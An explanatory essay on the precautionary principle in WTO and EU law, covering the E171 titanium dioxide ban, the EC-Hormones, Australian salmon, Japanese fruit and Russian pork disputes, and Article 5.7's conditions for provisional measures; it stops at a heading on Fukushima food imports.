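# Precautionary measures under scientific uncertainty in WTO and EU law, and the parallel with advanced AI

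## Acting before the science is settled: the basic ideas

Governments regulate many products before scientists have finished measuring their dangers. With food additives, pesticides, livestock hormones and genetically modified crops, incomplete evidence can point to harm while the studies that could settle the question are still years away. A government can wait for those studies or restrict the product in the meantime. The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay protective measures, though some versions are stronger than others. European Union law makes the principle part of environmental and health policy. World Trade Organization (WTO) law allows early restrictions more narrowly, chiefly as provisional measures under Article 5.7 of its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Some people now use similar reasoning to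 argue for restricting advanced artificial intelligence before anyone can say how dangerous it is.

### One study of a white pigment

Titanium dioxide, labelled E171 on European food, whitens chewing gum, sweets, icing and sauces. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food additives for the EU, concluded that the amounts people were eating were unlikely to pose a health risk. EFSA also asked for more studies because the data on the reproductive system had gaps, according to *Titanium dioxide* by the French food safety agency, ANSES.

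Within months, Bettini, Boutet-Robinet and colleagues (2017) reported a worrying result in *Food-grade TiO2 impairs intestinal and systemic immune homeostasis, initiates preneoplastic lesions*. They gave rats E171 in their drinking water for 100 days, at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Four of the eleven treated rats, and none of the untreated ones, developed aberrant crypt foci, which are small clusters of abnormal glands in the colon lining that can precede cancer.

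The finding is a reason for concern but far from proof that the pigment harms people. The lesions were not tumours, and eleven animals is a small group. The dose was several times the 1 to 3 milligrams per kilogram that the paper gives as the daily intake of young children, the most exposed consumers. The researchers found no DNA damage in the immune tissue of the gut after a week of treatment.

The French government ordered a review, according to The Jakarta Post's *France to ban titanium dioxide whitener in food from 2020* (2019). ANSES reported in 2017 that the results did not call EFSA's assessment into question, but that the study had revealed previously unidentified effects. It called for proper studies of cancer and reproduction. A standard cancer study in rats takes about two years, not counting the time needed to analyse the results or repeat them. In 2019 the agency reviewed the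 newer literature and found nothing that resolved the doubts. Rather than wait longer, France suspended the sale of food containing E171 from 1 January 2020, for one year with the possibility of renewal, according to *Titanium dioxide*, a page from INRAE, the public research institute whose scientists led the rat study.

### Hazard, risk and the two jobs of a regulator

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. Whether E171 can produce lesions in the colon is a question about hazard. Risk combines the likelihood that a hazard causes harm with how bad the harm would be, so the risk from E171 depends on how much of it people eat. If the pigment caused lesions only at doses that no child reaches, it would be a hazard that posed very little risk. Official texts sometimes blur this distinction. For example, the glossary in *The precautionary principle*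 (Bourguignon, 2015), written for the European Parliament, defines a hazard as a "situation or risk".

Scientific uncertainty is different from low probability. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, contrast death by lightning with death from mobile phone radiation. Both may be improbable, but the odds of a lightning strike are well documented, whereas nobody was sure that phones cause brain tumours at all. Bourguignon distinguishes uncertainty, where the kind of harm is known but its probability is not, from ignorance, where even the kind of harm is unknown. The rat study moved E171 some way from ignorance to uncertainty. Before 2017, regulators had no particular reason to worry that eating it might cause precancerous lesions. After the study, they knew which effect to look for but had no usable estimate of how often, if ever, it would occur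 in people.

Regulators separate risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment is the scientific evaluation of how likely a harm is and how serious it would be, while risk management is the political decision about what to do in light of that evaluation. For example, the European Commission asked EFSA to reassess the additive E171. In 2021, EFSA reported that it could no longer consider E171 safe because it could not rule out genotoxicity, the capacity to damage DNA. It therefore could not set a safe daily intake. EFSA's *Titanium dioxide* states that EFSA was not banning the additive, because that decision belonged to the Commission and the member states.

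Assessing a risk and deciding how to respond to it are less separate in practice than on an organisation chart. EFSA described the evidence for general toxic effects as inconclusive, and based its verdict on a concern that it could not rule out. Declining to call a substance safe for that reason involves a judgement about who should bear the doubt. That judgement came from EFSA's rules, which derive partly from an idea about air pollution.

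### From German air-pollution law to Rio

The precautionary principle began as the *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("foresight principle") of German environmental law. The West German government's first environmental programme, in 1971, held that policy should prevent future damage through precaution and planning instead of merely reacting to past damage (Bobbert 2025, *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*). The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, the main statute on air pollution, adopted this aim. The government declared precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy in 1976 and again in 1986.

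German lawyers distinguish precaution from an older duty, danger prevention. *Precautionary principle* (2021), a page by the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), says that danger prevention applies when damage is foreseeable with a reasonable degree of probability. Precaution applies earlier, when knowledge of the nature, extent, probability or causes of the damage is incomplete. Plausible or serious indications are then enough for the state to act. The economists Gollier and Treich, whom the OECD cites, describe prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for better scientific information. The French suspension of E171 fits this description of precaution, since a one-year measure is a decision about what to do while waiting.

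The idea entered international texts through declarations by ministers of the countries around the North Sea, and Bourguignon quotes two of these declarations. In 1987, the ministers accepted that controls on the most dangerous substances might be necessary before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990, they went further and promised action against persistent, toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link".

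The best-known formulation, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is more guarded than either. Governments adopted it at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that June. The declaration does not bind states as a treaty would, but later treaties and courts have borrowed its wording.

The principle applies only where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Because of the word "or", serious damage qualifies even if it is reversible, and on a literal reading so does permanent damage that is minor. The text does not say how serious damage must be, or how much evidence is needed to show that a threat exists.

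Where such a threat exists, "lack of full scientific certainty" may not be used as a reason for delay. Other reasons remain available, such as cost, a better alternative, or a judgement that the evidence is too weak to show a threat at all. The rule also does not require any particular measure.

Governments have a duty not to postpone measures, but it covers only "cost-effective" ones. The Bergen Declaration, a regional text from 1990, contains almost the same sentence without that adjective, so the Rio Declaration narrowed the duty by adding it. A cost-effective measure reaches a given level of protection at the lowest cost. Its benefits need not exceed its costs, but a ban does not qualify if a cheaper measure would protect equally well. Principle 15 also asks states to apply precaution "according to their capabilities", which lets poorer countries do less.

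Principle 15 concerns the environment, so it does not cover a whitener in chewing gum. The EU's Maastricht Treaty, signed the same year, also named the precautionary principle as a basis of environmental policy without defining it. European institutions have since extended the principle to food, consumer protection and human health, and the Commission set out this extension in a 2000 communication.

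### Three versions of the principle

People who invoke the precautionary principle may be making any of three claims, which Wiener and Rogers arrange from mildest to most demanding.

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is an example. A regulator with the 2017 rat study may restrict E171, and a manufacturer cannot defeat the restriction merely by pointing out that the science is unfinished. But the regulator may also reasonably decide to do nothing yet. Wiener and Rogers observe that this version rebuts a bad argument for inaction but leaves open what to do, given that full certainty never arrives.

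A stronger claim is that uncertainty justifies action. Its standard text is the Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 conference convened by an American environmental health network. The statement says that when an activity raises threats of harm, precautionary measures "should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. On this view, the rat study warrants some response, which could be a ban, a limit on the amount in each product, a warning label or a duty to run further tests.

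The most demanding claim is that a product must stay off the market until whoever wants to sell it has shown that it poses no risk, or an acceptable one. Bourguignon describes this version more strictly, as regulation until someone has proved "the absence of hazard". Hardly anything could pass that test, because almost any substance can do harm at some dose, whereas makers of medicines routinely show that a product's risk is acceptable.

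The EU already shifts the burden of proof for some products. In most sectors consumers must show that something on sale is dangerous, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the 2000 communication. In the case of E171, EFSA found that it could no longer confirm the pigment was safe, though it did not find that it harms people. Because E171 needed prior authorisation, this was enough to put the authorisation in doubt. For a product that needs no authorisation, the authorities would have had to show more than the same evidence established. Whether any of these versions of the principle is a sound rule for making decisions is a separate dispute, in which critics point out that restrictions carry their own risks.

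### Who makes the rules and who judges them

The WTO, founded in 1995, administers trade agreements among more than 160 members, nearly all of them states. Its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) governs rules that protect human, animal or plant life or health from pests, diseases, or additives, contaminants and toxins in food and feed. Only governments can bring a dispute. A member that objects to another's import rule must first ask for consultations. If these fail, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case and reports on whether the rule breaks an agreement. In health disputes, the panel can consult scientific experts. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats. WTO members then adopt the result unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to. No WTO body can strike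 down a national law, but a government that loses must bring its rule into line. If it doesn't, the winner may get permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Because the United States blocked new appointments, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore prevent a binding result by appealing. In 2020, the EU and some other members agreed to use arbitration among themselves as a substitute.

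In the EU, the European Commission, the executive, proposes legislation, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend and adopt it. These laws set general rules, such as that a food additive needs authorisation, and leave decisions on individual substances to the Commission. The member states scrutinise those decisions, and Parliament scrutinises many of them too. EFSA supplies the risk assessment. After EFSA's 2021 opinion on titanium dioxide (E171), the Commission proposed that October to withdraw the additive's authorisation, and the member states endorsed the proposal unanimously, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EC Adopts Ban on Use of Titanium Dioxide (E171) as a Food Additive*. The regulation took effect on 7 February 2022 and gave manufacturers six months to reformulate, according to the Irish food safety authority's notice *Titanium Dioxide is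 no Longer Authorised as a Food Additive*. National authorities enforce such rules. Companies directly affected by a rule can, under certain conditions, ask the EU's General Court to annul it, and that court's judgments can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law. National courts can also refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice.

### Protection or protectionism

Health rules keep out goods as effectively as tariffs do, and a government under pressure from its farmers or manufacturers may find them more convenient. The WTO Secretariat's guide to the SPS Agreement, reprinted in *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017), calls an unnecessary health restriction a "particularly deceptive and difficult barrier to challenge" because of its technical complexity. The agreement's negotiators were also bargaining over cuts in farm protection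 at the time, and according to Prévost (2003), in *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, they wanted to stop governments from using health rules to restore the protection they had agreed to cut. Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration likewise says that environmental trade measures should not be "a disguised restriction on international trade".

Trade law forbade discrimination long before 1995, so a government could restrict imports only as strictly as it restricted its own producers. Prévost explains that the negotiators thought this safeguard insufficient because a measure that treats domestic and foreign goods alike, on paper and in practice, can still shelter domestic producers. For example, if a country's own confectioners have already stopped using a certain colouring but their foreign rivals depend on it, a ban on the colouring applies to everyone but burdens only the foreign firms.

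Trade lawyers therefore looked to science as a second test, but precaution complicates this. If a government may act only on conclusive evidence, sham health rules are easy to catch, but genuine protection will often come too late. Allowing it to act whenever the evidence is inconclusive would let it act nearly always. In an October 1999 speech quoted in European Sources Online's *The precautionary principle, April 2000* (2000), Romano Prodi, then President of the Commission, said that scientific information is "always incomplete". He therefore asked how serious a health worry must be, and who must hold it, to justify restricting trade, and how complete the knowledge must become before a government lifts the restriction. Leon Brittan, a former EU trade commissioner, accepted precaution as legitimate but warned that an open-ended principle invited abuse.

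E171 shows how little an outsider can settle from the science alone. JECFA's *Titanium dioxide* (2024) records that this joint expert committee of two UN agencies reaffirmed a daily intake of "not specified" in 2023, a label food toxicologists use when they see no need for a numerical limit. British advisers also disagreed with EFSA. The Committee on Toxicity's *COT Statement on the Safety of Titanium dioxide (E171)* (2024) notes that the additive remains lawful in Great Britain. After reviewing the relevant studies together, the committee judged that titanium dioxide did not induce the colon lesions that had first raised concern, and its sister committee on mutagenicity thought a health concern from DNA damage unlikely. A foreign sweet-maker shut out of the EU market could cite JECFA and the British advisers and call the ban unscientific. The Commission could answer that its own assessor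 was unable to confirm safety and that the ban also applied to European confectioners. Both sides could be acting in good faith, and a judge could not choose between them on the word "precaution" alone.

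## The ordinary WTO rule: health measures must rest on a risk assessment

Under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a government that restricts a product on health grounds must normally have a scientific assessment of the danger, and that assessment must reasonably support the restriction. This gives judges a more definite test than the word "precaution" does. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures. The more caution the ordinary rule allows, the less often a government needs that exception.

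### What the articles require

Article 2.2 contains the basic obligation. WTO members may apply a health measure only as far as necessary to protect life or health. They must base it on scientific principles, and they may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence" unless Article 5.7 applies.

Article 5.1 makes this more specific by requiring members to base their measures on a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". Under Article 5.2, assessors must take into account the available scientific evidence and practical matters such as production methods, inspection and testing, quarantine, and whether a pest or disease is present in an area.

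Annex A defines risk assessment in two ways, depending on the danger. When imports might bring in a pest or disease, assessors must evaluate how likely it is to enter, establish itself or spread, and the biological and economic consequences, in light of the safeguards the government might apply. For additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed, they must evaluate the "potential for adverse effects" on human or animal health. A dispute over the food whitener E171 would fall under the second definition.

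Article 3 deals with international standards. For food, these come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a standard-setting body run by two UN agencies. The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), usually called *EC-Hormones*, reads the article as giving members three options. A member can adopt the international standard in full under Article 3.2, and judges will then presume that its measure is lawful until a challenger shows otherwise. It can base its measure on only part of the standard under Article 3.1, without that presumption. Or it can aim for more protection than the standard offers under Article 3.3, which requires a risk assessment. The Appellate Body concluded that even the "scientific justification" that Article 3.3 appears to offer as an alternative must meet Article 5.1.

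Articles 5.5 and 5.6 limit how a member pursues the protection it has chosen. Under Article 5.5, which concerns consistency, a challenger must show that the member demands different levels of protection in comparable situations, that the difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable, and that it results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Article 5.6 forbids measures that restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires. Here, a challenger must identify another measure that is technically and economically feasible, protects just as well and restricts trade significantly less. For example, an import ban would probably fail if testing each shipment would keep out the disease as effectively at an affordable cost.

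### How much risk to accept

A member's appropriate level of protection is the amount of risk it has decided to accept. Each member has what the WTO Appellate Body calls an "autonomous right" to set this level, so a government does not have to justify wanting more safety than Codex standards provide or its trading partners require. In a later 1998 ruling on Australia's ban on imported salmon, the Appellate Body confirmed that a member may even choose "zero risk".

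The panel in the salmon case worried that a government that refuses all risk could ban anything, which would make the risk assessment pointless. It reasoned that an import ban could not rest on a risk assessment premised on zero risk, because almost every import carries some remote possibility of harm.

The Appellate Body separated the evaluation of a risk from the decision about how much risk to tolerate. Suppose an assessment finds that a residue in meat will cause one extra cancer for every million consumers. On the same evidence, one country can accept that risk and admit the meat while another tolerates no risk and bans it. But if the assessment finds no sign of harm, even the stricter country has no basis for a ban, since it cannot rely on the fact that science never proves complete safety.

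### The hormones dispute

The leading case on these rules concerned six hormones that farmers gave to cattle to make them grow faster. Three occur naturally (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three are synthetic (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). In 1981 the EU, then called the European Communities, forbade farmers to give animals hormonal substances. It let national governments keep permitting all six except MGA for growth promotion until a detailed study of the effects was complete. The Council of Ministers ended that exception in 1985. The Court of Justice annulled the 1985 law on procedural grounds in February 1988, and the Council readopted essentially the same text two weeks later.

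The ban covered both European and imported meat, although vets could still use the natural hormones for treatment and for managing breeding. The United States and Canada allowed hormones for growth promotion, so the ban shut out much of their beef. Codex standards for the five hormones other than MGA supported their position. Codex had adopted those standards in 1995 by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

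The two countries brought complaints in 1996, and the same three panellists heard both. In August 1997 the panel found that the EU had no risk assessment to support the ban, had set inconsistent levels of protection, and had departed from the Codex standards without justification. The EU appealed, and so did the United States and Canada, which wanted further findings against the ban.

The EU did not invoke Article 5.7 because it regarded its ban as final, not provisional, as Prévost (2005) explains. It argued instead that the precautionary principle had become a rule of customary international law, or at least a general principle of law. Customary rules bind states because states follow them and regard them as obligatory. The EU said judges should therefore read Articles 5.1 and 5.2 in light of the precautionary principle, and that a government could act before all the world's scientists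 agreed on whether a risk existed or how large it was. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" and not a principle. Canada called it an emerging principle that might one day become law.

The Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution is a principle of general or customary law. It said that members' acceptance of it as one "appears less than clear", and that ruling on such an abstract question was unnecessary and probably imprudent. It also noted that the International Court of Justice had referred to new environmental norms in a judgment on Danube dams four months earlier, but had not named precaution as one of them.

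The Appellate Body said that the precautionary principle "finds reflection" in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, and also in the preamble and Article 3.3, which recognise each member's right to be more cautious than international standards. It added that when panels judge whether there is enough evidence, they should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where people might die or suffer other irreversible harm. But the agreement does not make precaution an excuse for breaking its other rules, so the principle could not override Articles 5.1 and 5.2, and the ban still needed a risk assessment.

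### What the Appellate Body accepted as evidence

Although the EU lost the argument about custom, it won several points that make Article 5.1 easier for a cautious government to satisfy. The panel had placed the burden of proof on the government imposing the measure. The Appellate Body reversed this, so a government doesn't have to defend a health measure until the complaining country has presented a credible case that the measure breaks the rules. The most demanding version of precaution would go much further and require the seller to prove that a product is safe.

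The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's view that a measure must match the conclusions of the risk assessment. A measure is "based on" an assessment if it has a "rational relationship" with it, meaning that the results reasonably support the measure. A government can rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation, and it need not prove that its legislators consulted the studies at the time. The Appellate Body told panels neither to defer completely to a government nor to redo its investigation, although the EU had wanted them to defer to any reasonable scientific decision. It developed this standard in a second hormones ruling in 2008.

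The panel had spoken of the "probability" of harm. The Appellate Body pointed out that the food definition in Annex A uses the word "potential", which requires only a possibility, and that the agreement sets no minimum magnitude of risk. Science can never establish with certainty that a substance will not harm anyone, but the Appellate Body said this theoretical uncertainty "is not the kind of risk" Article 5.1 covers. A government needs some evidence pointing to harm from the product, even if the harm is rare.

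It also accepted that, while most governments act on mainstream scientific opinion, others may act in good faith on a divergent view from "qualified and respected sources". Disagreement among scientists who have investigated the question can be a sign of uncertainty. The case for acting on a divergent view is stronger where the danger is life-threatening and appears imminent.

The EU could rely on a dissenting view from George Lucier, one of the experts advising the panel. He said that of every million women then alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. He estimated that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens, even if farmers used the hormones as prescribed. The Appellate Body calculated from this estimate that up to 371 of the EU's 371 million people could get cancer. But Lucier's figure was for women,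 so about half that number would be a fairer reading.

The Appellate Body objected to the estimate because Lucier had not derived it from his own research, or research he supervised, on hormone residues in treated meat, not because it was too small. The studies that did examine such residues had found the five hormones safe when farmers followed good veterinary practice, and one unsupported estimate was not enough to outweigh them. In effect, a government may rely on a single dissenting scientist, but only one who has studied the question.

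The EU's other main evidence had a similar weakness. In 1987 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, published reviews showing that these kinds of hormones can cause cancer. The Appellate Body considered the reviews relevant but too general, because they did not address residues in meat from cattle treated to promote growth. The reviews established a hazard without assessing the risk from eating the meat. The panel's experts had also said that JECFA, the UN food additives committee, had already considered these data when it judged the hormones safe.

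There was almost no evidence on MGA. The EU argued that studies of progesterone and related hormones were informative because MGA mimics progesterone, but it offered no study showing how similar the substances are or what MGA residues do to people who eat them. The United States and Canada had assessed MGA themselves but refused to hand over the studies, which they said were confidential. The Appellate Body still upheld the finding that the EU had no risk assessment for MGA. This is a difficult result for importing countries, because the exporter may hold the only data.

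The EU came closest to succeeding with its argument about misuse of the hormones. The favourable studies assumed good veterinary practice, but farmers might give too much of a hormone or inject it in the wrong place, and inspectors might fail to notice. The panel thought such problems belonged to risk management, not risk assessment. The Appellate Body disagreed. It held that assessors may consider risks as they arise in the real world, "where people live and work and die", and observed that the phrase "risk management" appears nowhere in the agreement.

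But the EU had not done that work. A European Parliament inquiry had looked into illegal hormone use and published its findings in 1989, but the EU did not give the panel the underlying studies. A paper from a 1995 conference set out a theoretical framework for analysing misuse but did not investigate what happened on farms or at borders. The Appellate Body called the paper, at best, the beginning of an assessment. Because there was no finished assessment of misuse and the other studies described proper use as safe, the Appellate Body concluded that the ban violated Article 5.1 and therefore Article 3.3.

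The exporters fared worse on Article 5.5. They pointed out that the EU banned the hormones because of a cancer risk but let farmers feed piglets carbadox, an antimicrobial that causes cancer by damaging DNA. The Appellate Body found this difference unjustifiable. But it did not find a disguised trade restriction, because European farmers were under the same ban and the public was really anxious about hormones, an anxiety heightened by scandals over black-market veterinary drugs. It also thought it absurd to compare added hormones with those that occur naturally in foods such as eggs and broccoli, because the EU could limit the natural ones only by intervening massively in ordinary life.

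The EU therefore lost without any finding that it had acted in bad faith. It kept the ban, and the United States and Canada later retaliated with tariffs.

### Australian salmon and the meaning of "likelihood"

The salmon ruling, from later the same year, shows that governments have less room for caution when the danger is a pest or disease. Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen Pacific salmon to keep out 24 fish diseases, and Canada challenged the ban. Australia relied on a 1996 government report. A 1995 draft had found the risk negligible, according to one of the panel's experts, but the final version gave more weight to what was unknown.

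The WTO Appellate Body divided Annex A's definition of a risk assessment for pests and diseases into three tasks. Assessors must identify the diseases and their possible consequences, evaluate how likely the diseases are to enter and spread, and evaluate how that likelihood would change under each safeguard the government might apply. Australia had completed only the first task. In its report, it often said only that a disease might arrive, and it listed quarantine options without properly comparing how much each would reduce the overall risk.

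The Appellate Body held that a risk assessment for pests and diseases must evaluate probability, not just identify a possibility, because the definition uses the word "likelihood", which means probability. Assessors can express the probability in words rather than as a figure, and it does not have to reach any minimum. For example, they might write that a virus is unlikely to become established because it rarely survives freezing and few fish scraps reach rivers. Writing only that the virus could survive in a frozen fish would not be enough, because that establishes only a possibility.

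The EU, a third party in the case, argued that the drafters could not have intended a stricter test for pests than for food. The Appellate Body thought the difference in wording was too great to ignore. It added that unknown and uncertain elements do not excuse a member from carrying out a proper assessment.

Australia also lost on Article 5.5, on facts less favourable than the EU's. It admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish, although the evidence suggested that they were at least as risky as the salmon. *The Weakest Link* (Atik 2004) identifies this inconsistency between levels of protection as a basis for the ruling. The WTO Appellate Body treated both the size of the difference and the lack of a proper risk assessment as warning signs of disguised protectionism. The second inference is harsh, since a government can do poor science while sincerely worrying about disease.

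Australia could still limit the risks from the fish after losing the case. In July 1999, the government replaced the ban with import conditions based on new risk analyses. Canada challenged those conditions too, but a panel upheld all but one provision, according to the legal scholar Matthew Taylor.

### How much precaution the ordinary rule allows

Under the two rulings, a government can refuse to accept even a tiny risk, rely on qualified scientists who disagree with the majority, and take account of how people actually use a product. But it cannot use caution as a substitute for evaluating the specific danger.

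The trade lawyer James Flett argues that none of this requires a special principle. In *If in Doubt, Leave it Out?* (2017), he describes precaution as one side of a broader principle of making rational judgements on the available information. The other side is the judgement "that risk is worth taking". He thinks that systematically adopting costly measures against low risks is unbalanced and has probably contributed to scepticism about precaution in the WTO.

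Flett's argument fits much of *EC-Hormones*. The Appellate Body asked whether the evidence reasonably supported the ban, and it considered prudence in answering that question. An appeal to precaution could not make up for the lack of a study of misuse. His account also explains why the same government might sensibly ban one product of uncertain safety and allow another that brings larger benefits.

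It fits less well with the freedom to choose a level of protection. A WTO member that wants zero risk does not have to show that avoiding the risk is worth the cost. Article 5.6 covers only comparisons between measures that achieve the same level of protection, so it does not test whether a country would be better off accepting slightly more risk in return for cheaper beef. A government can therefore use precaution to decide how much risk to accept, and the ordinary WTO rule does not restrict that choice. Flett may be right that governments often choose badly, but that does not make their policy unlawful.

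E171 is a borderline case. EFSA's 2021 opinion assessed a specific danger from this additive in food, which makes it a much better basis for a ban than the general cancer reviews in the hormones case. The contrary views of JECFA and the British advisers would not defeat the ban, since a government may follow qualified scientists who disagree with others. A challenger would argue that being unable to rule out harm is only theoretical uncertainty. The EU would have to reply that its doubts came from evidence about titanium dioxide, not from the general impossibility of proving anything safe.

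France's earlier suspension of E171 would have been harder to defend under Article 5.1, because it came before that opinion and rested on doubts that ANSES could not resolve. If there was too little evidence for anyone to make a proper risk assessment, France's natural defence would have been Article 5.7.

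## Article 5.7 and its four conditions

Article 5.7 applies when a government has some reason to worry about a product but too little evidence to assess the risk. The government may restrict the product temporarily, but it must look for the missing evidence and reconsider the restriction. Governments generally regard such temporary measures as a legitimate way to manage risk, which is why, according to Prévost, the negotiators of the SPS Agreement allowed them.

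### What the two sentences require

The article's first sentence allows a WTO member to "provisionally adopt" a health measure "where relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". The member must act "on the basis of available pertinent information", which can include information from international organisations and from the measures other members apply. The second sentence applies "in such circumstances". It requires members to seek whatever further information a "more objective assessment of risk" needs, and to reconsider the measure in that light "within a reasonable period of time".

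WTO judges derive four conditions from this wording:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, meaning that it does not permit an adequate risk assessment.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The government seeks the additional information that a more objective risk assessment needs.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

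Niu (2007), in *Can Article 5.7 of the WTO SPS Agreement be a Model*, treats the first two conditions as requirements for adopting a measure and the other two as obligations that keep the measure necessary and temporary. Niu notes that several treaties include the precautionary principle without legal conditions for its use, and proposes borrowing these four.

A government must meet all of them. The Appellate Body settled this in a dispute about fruit, usually called *Japan-Agricultural Products II*.

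### Japan and the codling moth

Codling moth larvae bore into apples and other fruit. Japan was free of the pest and wanted to keep it out. Under a 1950 law, it banned imports from the United States and other countries of eight products that could carry the moth: apples, cherries, peaches (including nectarines), walnuts, apricots, pears, plums and quince. An exporting country could get the ban on a product lifted if it proposed a treatment that protected Japan equally well and proved that it worked. In practice, exporters fumigated the fruit with methyl bromide, a toxic gas, and sometimes also kept it in cold storage.

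The United States accepted that it had to prove this once for each product, but objected to proving it again for each variety. After Japan approved the treatment for one variety of apple, growers who wanted to export another had to test how many moths different doses killed, then confirm the result on 10,000 insects. The United States said this took two to four years per variety. Japan was then importing two American apple varieties, and American exporters wanted to sell five more, according to The Japan Times' *WTO sides with U.S. in apple trade dispute* (1998).

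Japan suggested that variety might matter because fruit absorbs some of the gas, so a variety that absorbs more leaves less in the chamber to kill the insects. In some tests, the moths' exposure to the gas (its concentration multiplied by time) had differed between varieties. The WTO panel's expert advisers thought the mechanism possible but doubted that it made a practical difference. Exporters normally added a safety margin of 10 to 20 per cent to the dose that had killed every moth. Oil content affects how much gas walnuts absorb, but it varied more from year to year within a variety than between varieties in the same year. The panel found that no country had ever had to change a treatment approved for one variety to make it work on another.

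In October 1998 the panel concluded that Japan's testing rule for apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts lacked the sufficient scientific evidence that Article 2.2 requires. Japan argued in the alternative that the rule was a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The panel rejected this argument, and Japan appealed.

In *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body held that the four conditions of Article 5.7 are "cumulative", so a measure that fails any one of them is inconsistent with the article. Japan had argued on appeal that a government need only meet the conditions in the first sentence. The Appellate Body disagreed because Article 2.2 refers to Article 5.7 as a whole, and the words "in such circumstances" tie the second sentence to the first. Since Japan had not met the conditions on research and review, neither the panel nor the Appellate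 Body had to decide whether the evidence on varieties was insufficient.

### Research that tests the measure

Japan had a good deal of data. Every exporting country that applied for approval of a new variety submitted test results, and the agriculture ministry's research station in Yokohama had produced two studies. Japan said it was learning from experience and would accept a treatment for a whole product once enough varieties had passed.

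The panel agreed that experience can be a legitimate source of information. But the exporters had designed their studies to satisfy the testing rule, so the studies showed only whether a treatment worked on a particular variety. None, including the two from Yokohama, examined whether differences between varieties affect how well the treatment works. Japan could have kept collecting such results for decades without learning whether it needed the rule.

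The EU, a third party in the case, objected that Article 5.7 contains no procedure for collecting information. The Appellate Body agreed, and added that the article requires no particular result because the duty is only to "seek" information. But it held that the information must be "germane" to a risk assessment. For a plant pest, that means evidence about how likely the pest is to enter and spread under the safeguards a government might use.

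The same test would apply to the French suspension of E171. A long-term cancer study in rats would be germane, and so would a survey of how much E171 children eat. Better methods for detecting E171 in imported sweets would not be, because they would help inspectors enforce the suspension without showing whether it was needed. France would not lose merely because a properly designed cancer study produced ambiguous results, but it might well lose if ANSES called for studies and nobody commissioned them.

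### How long is reasonable?

The United States counted from the 1950 law and argued that a measure 48 years old could hardly be provisional. The panel used later dates. Japan had first lifted its ban for a single variety, a Hawaiian papaya, in 1969, and had first admitted American fruit from the codling moth list in 1978. Even counting from 1978, Japan had had 20 years to investigate the question for these products.

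The legal duty to review was much more recent, because the SPS Agreement took effect only in January 1995. Japan and the EU argued that the time for review should be counted from that date, and the EU added that four years was not unreasonable. The Appellate Body accepted that the duty dated from 1995 but still found that Japan had taken too long.

The length of a reasonable period depends on the circumstances of each case, including how hard the additional information is to obtain and the nature of the provisional measure, so the ruling set no general time limit. It doesn't explain how the nature of the measure matters, although a total ban presumably calls for a quicker review than a labelling rule. The missing information was easy to get, which weakened Japan's case. The panel's experts thought that a study of varieties would mainly involve measuring how much gas each one absorbed. One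 of them, Patrick Ducom, pointed out that a fumigation takes two hours and gives its result immediately.

This approach gives governments more time when evidence takes longer to gather. A government waiting for a two-year cancer study in rats could hardly complete a useful review after six months. If a harm takes decades to appear in people, a provisional ban could lawfully last for decades, as long as the government kept seeking evidence and reviewing the ban. Exporters may find that hard to accept, but a fixed deadline would force governments to lift restrictions just because a question was hard to answer.

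### How little information can support a measure

*Japan-Agricultural Products II* left open how much a government must know before it acts. In its 2008 rulings on the hormones dispute, the Appellate Body required a "rational and objective relationship" between the information about a risk and the provisional measure. This resembles the link that Article 5.1 requires between a measure and a risk assessment, but a provisional measure can rest on much less information. *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement* (Lang, 2008) describes the threshold as at least some evidence of potential risk.

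The 2017 rat study of E171 would probably meet that threshold, even though it could not show whether or how often the additive harms people. Other members' measures also count as pertinent information under the article, so a country with few toxicologists could cite the French suspension as part of its case. It would still have to look for better evidence.

The information must also bear on the goods that the measure covers. A disease outbreak among pigs in Lithuania is a good reason to worry about Lithuanian pork, but it is little evidence about pork from Spain. *Russian Federation* (Alcover, 2017) recounts that Russia stopped accepting pigs and pig products from the whole EU after African swine fever, a highly contagious disease of pigs, appeared in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. The panel found that Russia had not assessed the risk from areas without the disease. According to Mondaq's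 *The dispute on the importation of pigs and certain pig products*, Russia could not rely on Article 5.7 for the EU-wide ban either, because it had not based the ban on available pertinent information, sought more information or reviewed the ban in time.

### Food imports after Fukushima

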